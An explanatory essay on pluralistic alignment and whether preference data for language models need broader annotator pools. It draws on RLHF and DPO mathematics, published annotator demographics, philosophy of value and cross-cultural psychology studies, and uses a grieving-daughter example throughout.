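# Does pluralistic value specification require broader annotator pools for AI preference data?

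## How preference data shapes a model, and what pluralism asks of it

Preference data record which of two or more responses to a prompt a person judged better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data late in training to turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The people who make the judgements are called annotators (also labelers or crowdworkers), and as a group they are the annotator pool.

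Preference data are also a way to specify values. Value specification means setting out, through data, written principles or both, which values a model should act on and what those values require in concrete cases. Preference data do this by example. If annotators keep choosing the consoling reply, nobody has to write down that consolation comes before practical advice. But people with different values would choose differently. Pluralistic alignment aims to train a model that serves people with differing values instead of assuming they share one set. Whether this requires a broader annotator pool depends partly on how a single judgement affects a model's behaviour.

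### From one judgement to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that her father died last month and asks how to get through it. The model generates two responses, called the candidate set. One suggests prayer, the mourning rites of her faith and the hope of reunion. The other suggests leaning on friends, seeing a bereavement counsellor and giving herself time to grieve. Both are free of writing errors, so the annotator's choice depends on what he or she thinks comfort is.

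OpenAI documented an early version of the pipeline in detail for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. No person judged anything in this step,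 but the annotators still had a large influence on the result. They preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows for a prompt x and responses A and B:

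P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on the difference in reward. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. If 70% of them prefer the secular reply to the grieving daughter, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points in that reply's favour, regardless of which annotators make up the 70%.

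Fine-tuning then pursues this objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average reward of the responses y that the model π produces. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

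The size of β affects how strongly the trained model favors the majority's reply. At the optimum, the new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives the religious and secular replies equally often and the reward gap is 0.85, then with β at 1 the trained model gives the secular reply 70% of the time, exactly matching the annotators' split. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of the secular reply become about 4,800 to one. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. Real training stops well short of the optimum but moves the model toward it, which is one way a minority's preferences can disappear from a model trained with a single reward.

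Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same mathematics to express the reward of a response through how much more probable the model makes it than the starting model did. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is simpler to run, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption and the same annotators, so it doesn't change whose choices shape the model.

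### Three things pluralism could mean

A model that has learned from a 70–30 split will tend to give every mourner the same kind of reply. It is less obvious what the model should do instead, and *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three possibilities.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The grieving daughter would read that many people find strength in prayer and the customs of their faith and that others find it in friends or counselling, along with what each might look like for her. Someone still has to decide which answers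 to include, and deciding badly produces false balance.

A steerably pluralistic model adopts a stated perspective on request. If the daughter says she is a practising Catholic, the reply includes the funeral Mass and prayers for the dead. If she says she does not believe in God, the reply leaves God out. The model succeeds only if its reply is faithful to the perspective. A reply that merely changes with the label may be a stereotype, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes hide differences among the people they describe.

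A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of answers in a population. If 60% of the people in some country would offer a mourner religious comfort, the model does so in 60% of its replies to mourners. Choosing a reply by chance is an odd way to help one person in distress, and Sorensen and colleagues instead propose using such models to simulate populations or pilot surveys. A distributionally pluralistic model also needs a specified target population, which a general-purpose assistant does not obviously have.

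These aims require different things from an annotator pool. Overton coverage suffers if nobody in the pool would recognise the religious reply as a good one, but it does not require any particular proportion of believers. Steerability requires judges who know the perspective from the inside and can tell a faithful reply from a caricature. Only the distributional aim requires the right proportions, so a demand for "representative" annotators fits that aim well and the other two only loosely.

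In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) add that any claim of pluralism must also name the people it is measured against. In their hypothetical case, members of one group choose option A 80% of the time, and members of another group of equal size choose it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50%. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and an empirically grounded reference group. None of the 29 tested Overton coverage for a particular country or subgroup, so there is little evidence on whether models cover the views that, say, a religious minority itself regards as reasonable.

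### Who the annotators have been

OpenAI published demographic figures for its labelers before InstructGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that its labelers came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. It also argued that where people might disagree about the desired behaviour, the labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect.

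For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues picked people partly for how often they agreed with the researchers, both on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank responses, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. They also asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for, because they could not legally hire by demographic criteria. They wanted contractors who were sensitive to many groups, but their screening also filtered out some of the disagreement that a pluralist would want to keep. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or three to four people each. About 96% of the dataset was in English.

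Anthropic took a looser approach to collecting the helpfulness and harmlessness data described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Workers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The company largely let them decide what those words meant, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. However, by the time the researchers chose whom to keep working with on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, roughly 20 workers there had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers recruited US-based workers on the site after spot checks suggested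 that the general and international worker population gave poorer data, but they did not study that difference systematically.

| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic "select" workers | Anthropic general workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey replies | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| Religion reported | no | no | no |

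The select workers regularly received the high-priority tasks, while the general group mostly did occasional adversarial testing. The last row matters for the grieving daughter's case. Both companies published more about their annotators than most have since, but neither table shows whether any annotator was religious. A pool can vary in age, gender and ethnicity and still be uniform on the attribute that decides a given comparison.

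There is some evidence that narrow pools do less damage than these figures suggest. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of contractors who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. They also split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the annotators used in training to 69.6% on the held-out group. But the new contractors came from the same two vendors, and most prompts asked for things like drafting, brainstorming or factual answers, on which people of different faiths have little reason to disagree. The experiment shows that the model learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals, but it gives little evidence about people whom neither vendor would have reached, or about prompts where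 people's values differ. Even inside the pool, annotators agreed only about 73% of the time, and at Anthropic, workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time.

Google's paper on its dialogue model, *LaMDA* (2022), reported a similar imbalance, with too many raters aged 25 to 34. It named broader recruiting and "some type of statistical estimation" as possible remedies. Recruiting and reweighting have both been options since then.

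### What laboratories disclose now

Such tables have since become rare. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, used ten questions to examine the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), including how each developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Only the GPT, Claude and Llama projects had ever disclosed high-quality information about the process as a whole, all of it in early releases, and disclosure then declined sharply or ceased. Chalkidis found nothing about annotators from OpenAI after InstructGPT. Meta described the tests that annotators for Llama 2 had to pass but gave neither their number nor their demographics. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", without making clear whether these included preference data. The documentation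 for Gemma and Qwen contained nothing about annotators. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, summarise the finding by saying that reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training "virtually stopped" after 2022.

Chalkidis's audit ends with GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its model releases, still include a section on crowd workers. It takes up less than a page in each of the cards for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. According to a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, titled *Anthropic*, the company uses data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, a machine-written record of the Opus 4.8 card, describes how Anthropic contractually requires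 those platforms to provide fair pay and safe working conditions. This is close to the statement Chalkidis found in the Claude 3 card, which explained what the workers do and who manages them. How the company treats annotators is important, but this information does not help an outsider judge whose values they bring.

A developer's failure to describe its annotator pool does not prove that the pool is narrow. Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the lack of disclosure, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and other new capabilities, and the growing use of feedback that models generate from written principles. The kinds of people in the pool may also have changed. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two replies, and they presume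 that OpenAI trains on the answers. Anthropic states that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from users' feedback. Users far outnumber contractors, though they are self-selected. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* describes contractors with software engineering backgrounds who compare code from two models and choose the better version. Recruiting for expertise in this way may enlarge the pool without making its values more varied. Without published figures, nobody outside the companies can tell which of these tendencies is stronger.

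### Three questions inside one

The demand for broader pools conflates three questions that need separate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) already treats selecting evaluators and aggregating their feedback as different problems, and Ouyang and colleagues briefly raised all three questions when discussing the limits of their own work.

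Preference data depend partly on whom developers ask. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors did not represent the full range of people who would use the model or be affected by it. If no annotator would ever choose the religious reply, the data will not record a preference for it, and no later calculation can recover that preference. Developers would then need to recruit different people, as the PRISM project did across many countries, or get the missing information from another source.

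Another is how much each person's judgement counts. Suppose ten annotators in a hundred are religious and the model is meant for a country where half the population is. Religious people's preferences are then in the data but underrepresented, and giving those ten annotators more weight might be enough. Weights need not be based on population shares, either. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to the judgements of annotators from that group.

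Even with a perfectly recruited and weighted pool, the standard pipeline cannot keep disagreeing answers apart. It gives each response to a given prompt one reward, so it ranks the two replies the same way for every mourner who sends the same words. New annotators can reverse that ranking, but they cannot make it differ between a believer and an atheist. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and proposed models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. A company could make this change to its training method without hiring new annotators, provided its existing pool includes both believers and atheists and the data record which is which.

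## Shared values that take different forms in different cultures

The believer and the atheist who would answer the grieving daughter differently may care equally about consoling her. They disagree about the realisation of that value, which is the concrete act, practice or response that counts as living up to it (psychologists call this an instantiation). A survey asking how much each values compassion would find no difference, and a developer relying on it might conclude that either could judge replies on the other's behalf. That conclusion is safe only if people can recognise and judge the forms a value takes outside their own culture. Philosophers have argued about whether one value can have several legitimate forms, and psychologists have begun to measure how well people recognise unfamiliar forms.

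### One value, several specifications

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, defended Aristotle against the charge that his list of virtues merely described what one society admired. On her reading, he first identifies a sphere of life in which everybody has to act somehow, such as facing the fear of death or sharing scarce goods. This gives a "thin" definition of each virtue. Courage, for example, is whatever it is to respond well to the fear of death. He then looks for a "thick" definition, which specifies what responding well involves, and here people disagree. Nussbaum compares them to people who hear the same thunder but disagree about whether Zeus or a scientific explanation accounts for it. Similarly, she treats Christian humility and Aristotle's "greatness of soul" as competing accounts of the right attitude to one's own worth.

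Critical debate can resolve some of these disagreements by eliminating one of the views. Nussbaum expects this to happen to the view of justice behind a law in the Greek city of Cyme that convicted a man of murder if the accuser could bring enough of his own relatives as witnesses. Other differences can remain because they are forms of the same value. Her general account of friendship includes mutual benefit, goodwill, enjoyment and some form of shared life, and the different visiting customs of friends in England and ancient Athens can both fit it. Sometimes a society may choose one form for convenience, and sometimes its circumstances make one form the only legitimate choice there.

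In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) applies a similar idea to politics. She lists ten "central capabilities", things that every person should be able to do or be, such as living a life of normal length, playing, and forming attachments to others, including grieving for them. A capability is an opportunity, and people may use it differently or not at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes capabilities as "multiply realized" and gives the example of two people with the same opportunity to play, one of whom swims while the other volunteers at a homeless shelter. Nussbaum also lets nations spell out the list differently to suit their histories and traditions, but they may not, for example, give women half as many votes as men or religious minorities less freedom than the majority.

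She leaves most of this detail to each country's constitutional law, and adds that there is no world government, accountable to everyone, that could supply it globally. A company whose assistant serves users in many countries has the same problem. Someone has to decide what a caring or respectful reply looks like in each place, and by default the annotators and the people who write their guidelines do.

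Communitarians such as Michael Walzer, who hold that moral norms belong to particular communities, doubt that a universal list can work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that such a list is either too thin to be useful or tacitly includes premises that not everyone shares. "Console the mourner" is too thin to determine which of the two replies to the grieving daughter is better. This is a reason to ask people who know her way of life, and it is compatible with Nussbaum's view that the general value is shared.

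The objection Nussbaum considers most serious is that the experiences meant to anchor each virtue may themselves differ between cultures. She cites Michel Foucault's work on the ancient Greeks, who saw sexual desire as an appetite to master, like hunger and thirst, and attached little moral importance to the partner's sex. She concludes that it would be naive to treat modern debates about homosexuality as a continuation of theirs. If grief varied this much, religious and secular replies would be answers to different problems. Outsiders might also fail to see what a foreign custom was for, a possibility that experiments can test.

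### Values that depend on a practice

In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) argued that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices that sustain them. He calls this the special social dependence thesis. His general thesis is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on practices, either in this direct way or through other values that do. One of his examples is opera, whose particular excellences could not exist before people began to stage, attend and discuss operas. Another is marriage between partners who choose each other. Practices create bad things along with good ones, so the customs that make friendship possible also make it possible to betray a friend.

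Raz also thinks that people put general values into practice through more specific ones, as when a society expresses respect for freedom by upholding the rule of law. A society can do this without having a concept of the general value. Raz's view is close to Nussbaum's idea of specification, but it gives a further reason why an outsider might not think of a local form. Outsiders have to learn about the Jewish custom of shiva, a week in which mourners stay at home and receive visitors, because people had to create it and nobody could work it out from the idea of consolation alone.

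Outsiders may also be able to judge. On Raz's account, people can know a value from records long after the practice has died out, as they can with Greek tragedy. Participants may have only a dim idea of the value their practice sustains, but they share knowledge of what it requires of them. A Jewish annotator is therefore a good source on whether a reply gets shiva right, but may be no better than anyone else at explaining why the custom helps. For well-documented customs, a language model's training text may already contain much of what an insider would say. Insiders matter more where a practice is poorly recorded or has changed since people wrote about it.

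Neither Raz nor Nussbaum is a relativist. A radical relativist holds that every standard of value is valid only where people practise it, or under some similar social condition. Raz thinks some values need a supporting practice to exist, but that a practice is never enough to create a value, since people can sustain practices that are worthless or evil. He also thinks that once a value exists, it applies everywhere, including in societies that do not appreciate it. Nussbaum compares a good choice to a navigator's decision, which depends on the weather but is not correct merely "for" that navigator.

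This difference affects how much authority annotators have. If relativism were true, a community's members could settle what a good reply is for that community, but if Nussbaum and Raz are right, their verdict is only evidence and can be mistaken. Nussbaum goes further and refuses to derive values from people's existing preferences, because these may be distorted. She judges arguments by their quality rather than by how many people support them. Her work therefore gives developers a reason to learn about local forms of a value, but not to let a majority of annotators decide which forms are legitimate.

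Value pluralism holds that there are many values and that they do not reduce to one another or to a common scale. Nussbaum accepts it, arguing that a nation cannot make up for a lack of religious freedom by giving people more food or money. Pluralism is separate from multiple realisability, which concerns how many forms a single value can take. Someone could believe that only consolation matters in a reply to a mourner and still recognise many ways of offering it.

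Pluralism raises a different problem for preference data, because a reward model combines all considerations into one number. This does less damage if people can still rank options that involve different values. Nussbaum thinks they often can, even in tragic cases where every option wrongs someone. The economist Amartya Sen argues that the options in some tragic cases cannot be ranked. If he is right, an annotator who has to choose between two replies will sometimes record a preference they do not have.

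### What students in three countries had in mind

Most psychological research on values across cultures uses Shalom Schwartz's model, which groups 56 values, such as equality, wealth and obedience, into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The types form a circle. People who rate one type highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, while types on opposite sides conflict. The circle's two axes run from openness to conservation and from concern for others to self-enhancement.

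*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) starts with evidence that countries differ little on this model. The model's structure is very similar in more than 80 countries. In more than 50, people rate benevolence, universalism and self-direction as most important, and tradition and power as least. The paper cites an analysis by Ronald Fischer and Schwartz in which a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the variation between individuals. If ratings follow a bell curve and two countries' averages lie a typical distance apart, a random person from the higher-rating country would give a higher rating than a random person from the other country only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

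Hanel and colleagues suggest that many people believe foreigners have different values partly because they see one another's behaviour, which can differ even when the abstract values match. Their main example is Turkey, where earlier research found that people value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less strongly. In most other European countries, people who care more about equality in general also tend to care more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative. Anyone who used Turkish ratings of "equality" to predict which reply about a daughter's education Turkish users would prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

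For their first study, Hanel and colleagues recruited 630 people, most of them students: 189 in João Pessoa in north-eastern Brazil, 214 in Dharwad in south-western India, and 227 at Cardiff University in Wales. They chose the 23 of Schwartz's values whose realisations they expected to vary most. Each participant received four of them and described typical situations in which each one mattered, who was involved and what those people did. Between 23 and 44 people in each country answered for each value. The researchers counted how often words recurred, reread the answers in context and noted every act that at least half of a country's respondents had mentioned.

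Very few acts met that standard. There were seven in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India, and they covered only 11 of the 23 values. Brazilians and Britons both linked pleasure to time with friends and family. Only two acts showed a gap of at least 50 percentage points between any two countries:

- For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, against 3% of Indians.
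- For creativity, 57% of Britons mentioned art, against 6% of Indians.

Smaller differences often reflected local conditions. Some Brazilians, whose country had a murder rate 25 times Britain's, linked family security to electric fences. They also linked success to passing the entrance exams for secure and prestigious jobs. Indians brought up caste when they wrote about equality. Brazilians in the dry north-east mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment more often than people in rainy Wales did. Climate doesn't fully explain this, because Indian participants hardly mentioned saving water even though shortages are part of daily life around Dharwad. Hanel and colleagues suggest that they took saving water for granted, or saw it as a household necessity with little connection to the environment.

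The two large gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because both involve India. Indian participants wrote in English, which was not a first language for most of them, and the researchers struggled to interpret many of their answers. Brazilians also wrote nearly three times as much about the environment as Indians did, which gave them more chances to mention any particular act. Between Brazil and Britain, where the data were better, no act showed a gap of 50 points. Hanel and colleagues had expected countries to differ more in the realisations of values than in their importance. They concluded instead that both varied more within countries than between them.

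People answering an open question of this kind also leave out what they find too obvious to say. Earlier research found that people in Britain often illustrate equality with the treatment of women and Black people, but the Cardiff participants mentioned neither group. People who leave an act off their list may therefore still think of it when it matters.

### Recognising another country's examples

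In their second study, Hanel and colleagues tested whether people could connect an act to the value that had prompted it. They recruited 427 students in João Pessoa and 250 in Cardiff, and left out India because of the quality of the earlier answers. They used 138 acts, six for each value. Some came mainly from Brazilian answers in the first study, some mainly from British ones and some from both, and the researchers added a few of their own. Each participant saw one act per value and chose which of six values it promoted most, or answered "don't know". The researchers counted an act as correctly matched if participants chose the original value significantly more often than any other answer.

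| Where the act came from | Matched by Brazilians | Matched by Britons |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly Brazilian answers | 37 of 57 | 37 of 56 |
| Mainly British answers | 34 of 46 | 45 of 46 |
| Answers from both countries | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Added by the researchers | 10 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| All acts | 94 of 138 | 110 of 137 |

Britons matched Brazilian acts to values as well as Brazilians did. For instance, they had seldom mentioned saving water in the first study, but they readily matched it to protecting the environment. Hanel and colleagues compare this to the way few people name a penguin when asked for an example of a bird, though most know that it is one. The result offers some reassurance that people in different cultures are talking about the same things.

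Brazilians had more trouble with British acts. They missed 12 of 46, while Britons missed only one. Hanel and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but their test compared only the totals matched, 34 and 45, and did not account for how few acts the Britons missed. The gap between the two failure rates would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the misses. Of the six acts for protecting the environment, Brazilians missed only installing heat insulation, which is less obviously useful in a hot coastal city. Translation may explain others. Brazilians matched none of the six acts for "a varied life", including the three that came from Brazil, which suggests that the Portuguese phrase did not mean quite the same thing.

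For five acts, the two groups answered very differently. Most Britons (75%) connected travelling with freedom, while most Brazilians (84%) connected it with pleasure. "Living your own life and not following the crowd" meant freedom to 83% of Britons, but 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline and only 1% chose freedom. Most Britons connected customer service with helpfulness, and most Brazilians with social justice. Five acts are a small share of the total, but they matter to developers who write down principles to avoid the problem of annotators, because an instruction to prefer the reply that better respects freedom would lead British and Brazilian readers to look for different things.

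### Supplying, recognising and ranking

The implications of these results depend on what annotators are asked to do. Some write example answers from scratch, as the InstructGPT contractors did, so their answers depend on what comes to mind unprompted. Suppose 40 annotators each write one answer about protecting the environment. If 3% of people like them would think of putting rubbish in a bin, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the 40 answers will mention it. If 62% would think of it, about 25 answers will. A narrow pool of this size will often mention the unfamiliar act at least once, but in so few answers that a model trained to imitate them will seldom suggest it.

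Other annotators only compare answers that a model has written. If one of those answers expresses a value in a way typical of another culture, Hanel and colleagues' second study suggests that outsiders will usually recognise the value. But the study asked people directly which value an act promoted, and annotators comparing two replies are not normally asked this. An earlier experiment by Maio and others, which Hanel and colleagues cite, found that people acted on a value more after thinking about a typical example of it than after thinking about an unusual one. An annotator might therefore agree, if asked, that an unfamiliar custom shows respect, yet give it little weight when choosing the better reply. Outsiders' results at matching acts to values are probably an upper limit on how well they would do in ordinary annotation.

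An annotator can also recognize the value that two replies share without knowing which reply is better. A secular annotator can see that both replies to the grieving daughter offer consolation, but to choose between them on her behalf, he or she would have to know that prayer comes first in her community, or that a reply without it would seem cold. Hanel and colleagues did not ask anyone to rank acts that served the same value, so their study leaves open how well outsiders can do this. Researchers could test that with a modest extension in which each group ranks acts that both groups match to the same value, and then predicts the other group's ranking. If the predictions were accurate, a narrow pool with good instructions might be adequate for many prompts; otherwise, developers would need judges from the group itself.

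The samples limit how far these findings generalise. Participants were typically university students in their early twenties from the upper middle class, and between 65% and 89% of each sample were women. Hanel and colleagues point out that people close to retirement would be unlikely to link success with entrance exams. Students in different countries may also be more alike than the wider populations are, which would make the countries look more similar than they are. The matching study covered only Brazil and Britain, so it provides little evidence about cultures that are further apart.

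Even so, values vary widely within each country, so nationality is not a reliable substitute for them. A developer who hires annotators in 20 countries, but only from universities, may miss much of the disagreement within each country. A quota by country would treat the grieving daughter's Catholic and atheist neighbours as interchangeable because they share a nationality.

### Importance, realisation or priority

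Before recruiting annotators, a developer can ask how groups differ over a value. They may differ in how important they think it is, what they think it requires, or what they are willing to give up for it when it conflicts with something else.

| Groups differ in | How the difference appears | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | They rate the abstract value differently | Survey ratings from a representative sample |
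| Realisation | They rate the value alike but name different acts, or rank the same acts differently | Open-ended examples from members of each group, followed by members' rankings of them |
| Priority | They agree on the value and on what it requires, but choose differently when it conflicts with another | Comparisons between replies that each sacrifice one value for the other, judged by members of each group |

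If two groups differ in how much they value consolation, existing surveys may already show this, and a developer whose pool contains both groups could adjust the groups' weights. If they agree that consolation matters but one thinks first of prayer and the other of friends, more survey ratings will not help. The developer needs examples from both groups, and people who can tell it which examples are central and which are merely acceptable. It does not need many of these people if it only wants to make sure that the candidate set contains good versions of both replies.

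Values can also conflict, as when the daughter asks whether her father suffered at the end and the honest answer is that he probably did. Two people may agree on what honesty and kindness each require here and still disagree about which should give way. Asking them to choose between a frank reply and a gentler, less complete one would reveal this disagreement, but asking them for more examples of kindness would not.

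The Turkish findings could reflect more than one kind of difference. Some Turkish respondents may think that equality concerns the treatment of rich and poor and has little to do with the sexes, which would be a difference in realisation. Others may agree that unequal treatment of women violates equality but put tradition or family first, which would be a difference in priority. To tell these apart, a researcher could describe a family that pays for a son's education but not a daughter's, and ask first whether this is unequal and then whether it is wrong. People who say it is not unequal differ over what equality requires, while people who say it is unequal but not wrong give priority to something else. Neither answer settles whether a model should go along with the family's choice, which on Nussbaum's view depends on the arguments for it.

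Differences in how groups prioritise values are the hardest to infer from existing data, because answers to value questionnaires barely predict which value people will put first in a concrete situation. A group that favours frankness about a death may favour tact about a failed exam, so its members need to judge both cases.

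## What the annotators are there to supply

Once members of a group have judged a frank reply and a tactful one, the developer must decide how to use their judgments. It could overrule them, treat them as information about what the group thinks, or consider itself bound by them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three similar roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) Developers seldom say which role they have in mind, and Coyne argues that each calls for a different annotator pool.

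### One joke, three roles

Suppose a user writing a wedding speech asks a model for a joke about the groom's Catholic family. The model offers one about confession, and the developer asks annotators whether the joke is too offensive to output.

Under extension, the annotators stand in for designers who have no time to look at every joke. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Under evidence, the annotators know something the designers do not, so it would be irrational to ignore them. This might be a fact about the joke, such as whether it plays on an old slur, or a fact about what some community thinks of it. Under authority, the annotators' answer gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Applied to the joke, Coyne's recommendations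 come out as follows:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check answers | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to answer as the designers would | Does this joke fit company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or against one another | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, would this joke harm anyone? | Against one another | Usually the majority verdict |
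| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this joke offensive? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Keep the percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this joke? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

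How to check annotators' work depends on whether there is one right answer. Under extension there is, and an annotator who disagrees with their colleagues has misread the designers. But if 40% of a country would find the joke offensive, two people picked from it at random will agree about the joke only 52% of the time. A developer that set out to measure that variation would discard it by dropping annotators who disagree with their colleagues.

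Under extension, the breadth of the annotator pool doesn't matter. Coyne calls worries about unrepresentative pools "simply misplaced" and would expect the annotators to resemble the designers. The exception is when the designers want to follow a community's standards. They should then choose annotators who know those standards, as they would under evidence.

When annotators supply evidence about facts, their variety matters more than getting their proportions right. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know, and argues that often only people in a position to be hurt can foresee how. Adding annotators is not enough by itself, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. If each of 11 annotators independently has a 70% chance of judging the joke correctly, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if the joke turns on a slur that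 most outsiders miss, each might have only a 40% chance, and the majority is then right 25% of the time. Hiring more people who miss the slur makes a wrong majority more likely. Adding two or three people who know it will not fix this if the developer takes a simple majority, so the developer has to select for that knowledge or give it extra weight.

For offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating annotators as evidence of the community's views, because a joke's offensiveness depends on the community's standards. A broad sample is the default way to learn those standards, though a few people who know them well might be enough. But the developer asked annotators whether the joke was *too* offensive to output, which combines a question a survey can answer with a decision about how much offense is acceptable. If 35% of Catholics object, somebody still has to decide whether 35% is too many. Coyne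 holds that where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, annotators should not serve as evidence, but either of the other roles, extension or authority, may fit.

Authority is the only role that always requires a representative pool, because representing the public is the annotators' main claim to be obeyed.

### Splitting the work by dimension

Existing pipelines mix these roles. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which fits their screening of annotators for agreement. But they also asked annotators about sensitive speech, which makes more sense if annotators know things that researchers do not. Anthropic gave its workers hands-off instructions, which fits the evidence role, but it also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which diluted the workers' judgement with the researchers'. Coyne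 calls such conflicts self-defeat and considers these two minor.

Vague instructions cause a less visible failure, which Coyne calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might apply company policy, another her own conscience, and a third her guess at what most people think. Coyne suggests this may explain some of the low agreement researchers report. If so, part of the 27% disagreement among InstructGPT's annotators came from people answering different questions, and a pluralist who preserved all of it would preserve confusion along with differences in values. A developer could check by asking annotators after a session whose standard they had applied.

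Coyne considers misattribution especially harmful. A company might present its annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping the power to screen and overrule them. It would appear to share responsibility for outputs that it controls. Outsiders can spot this when a company advertises diverse annotators but its methods section describes removing those who disagree with staff.

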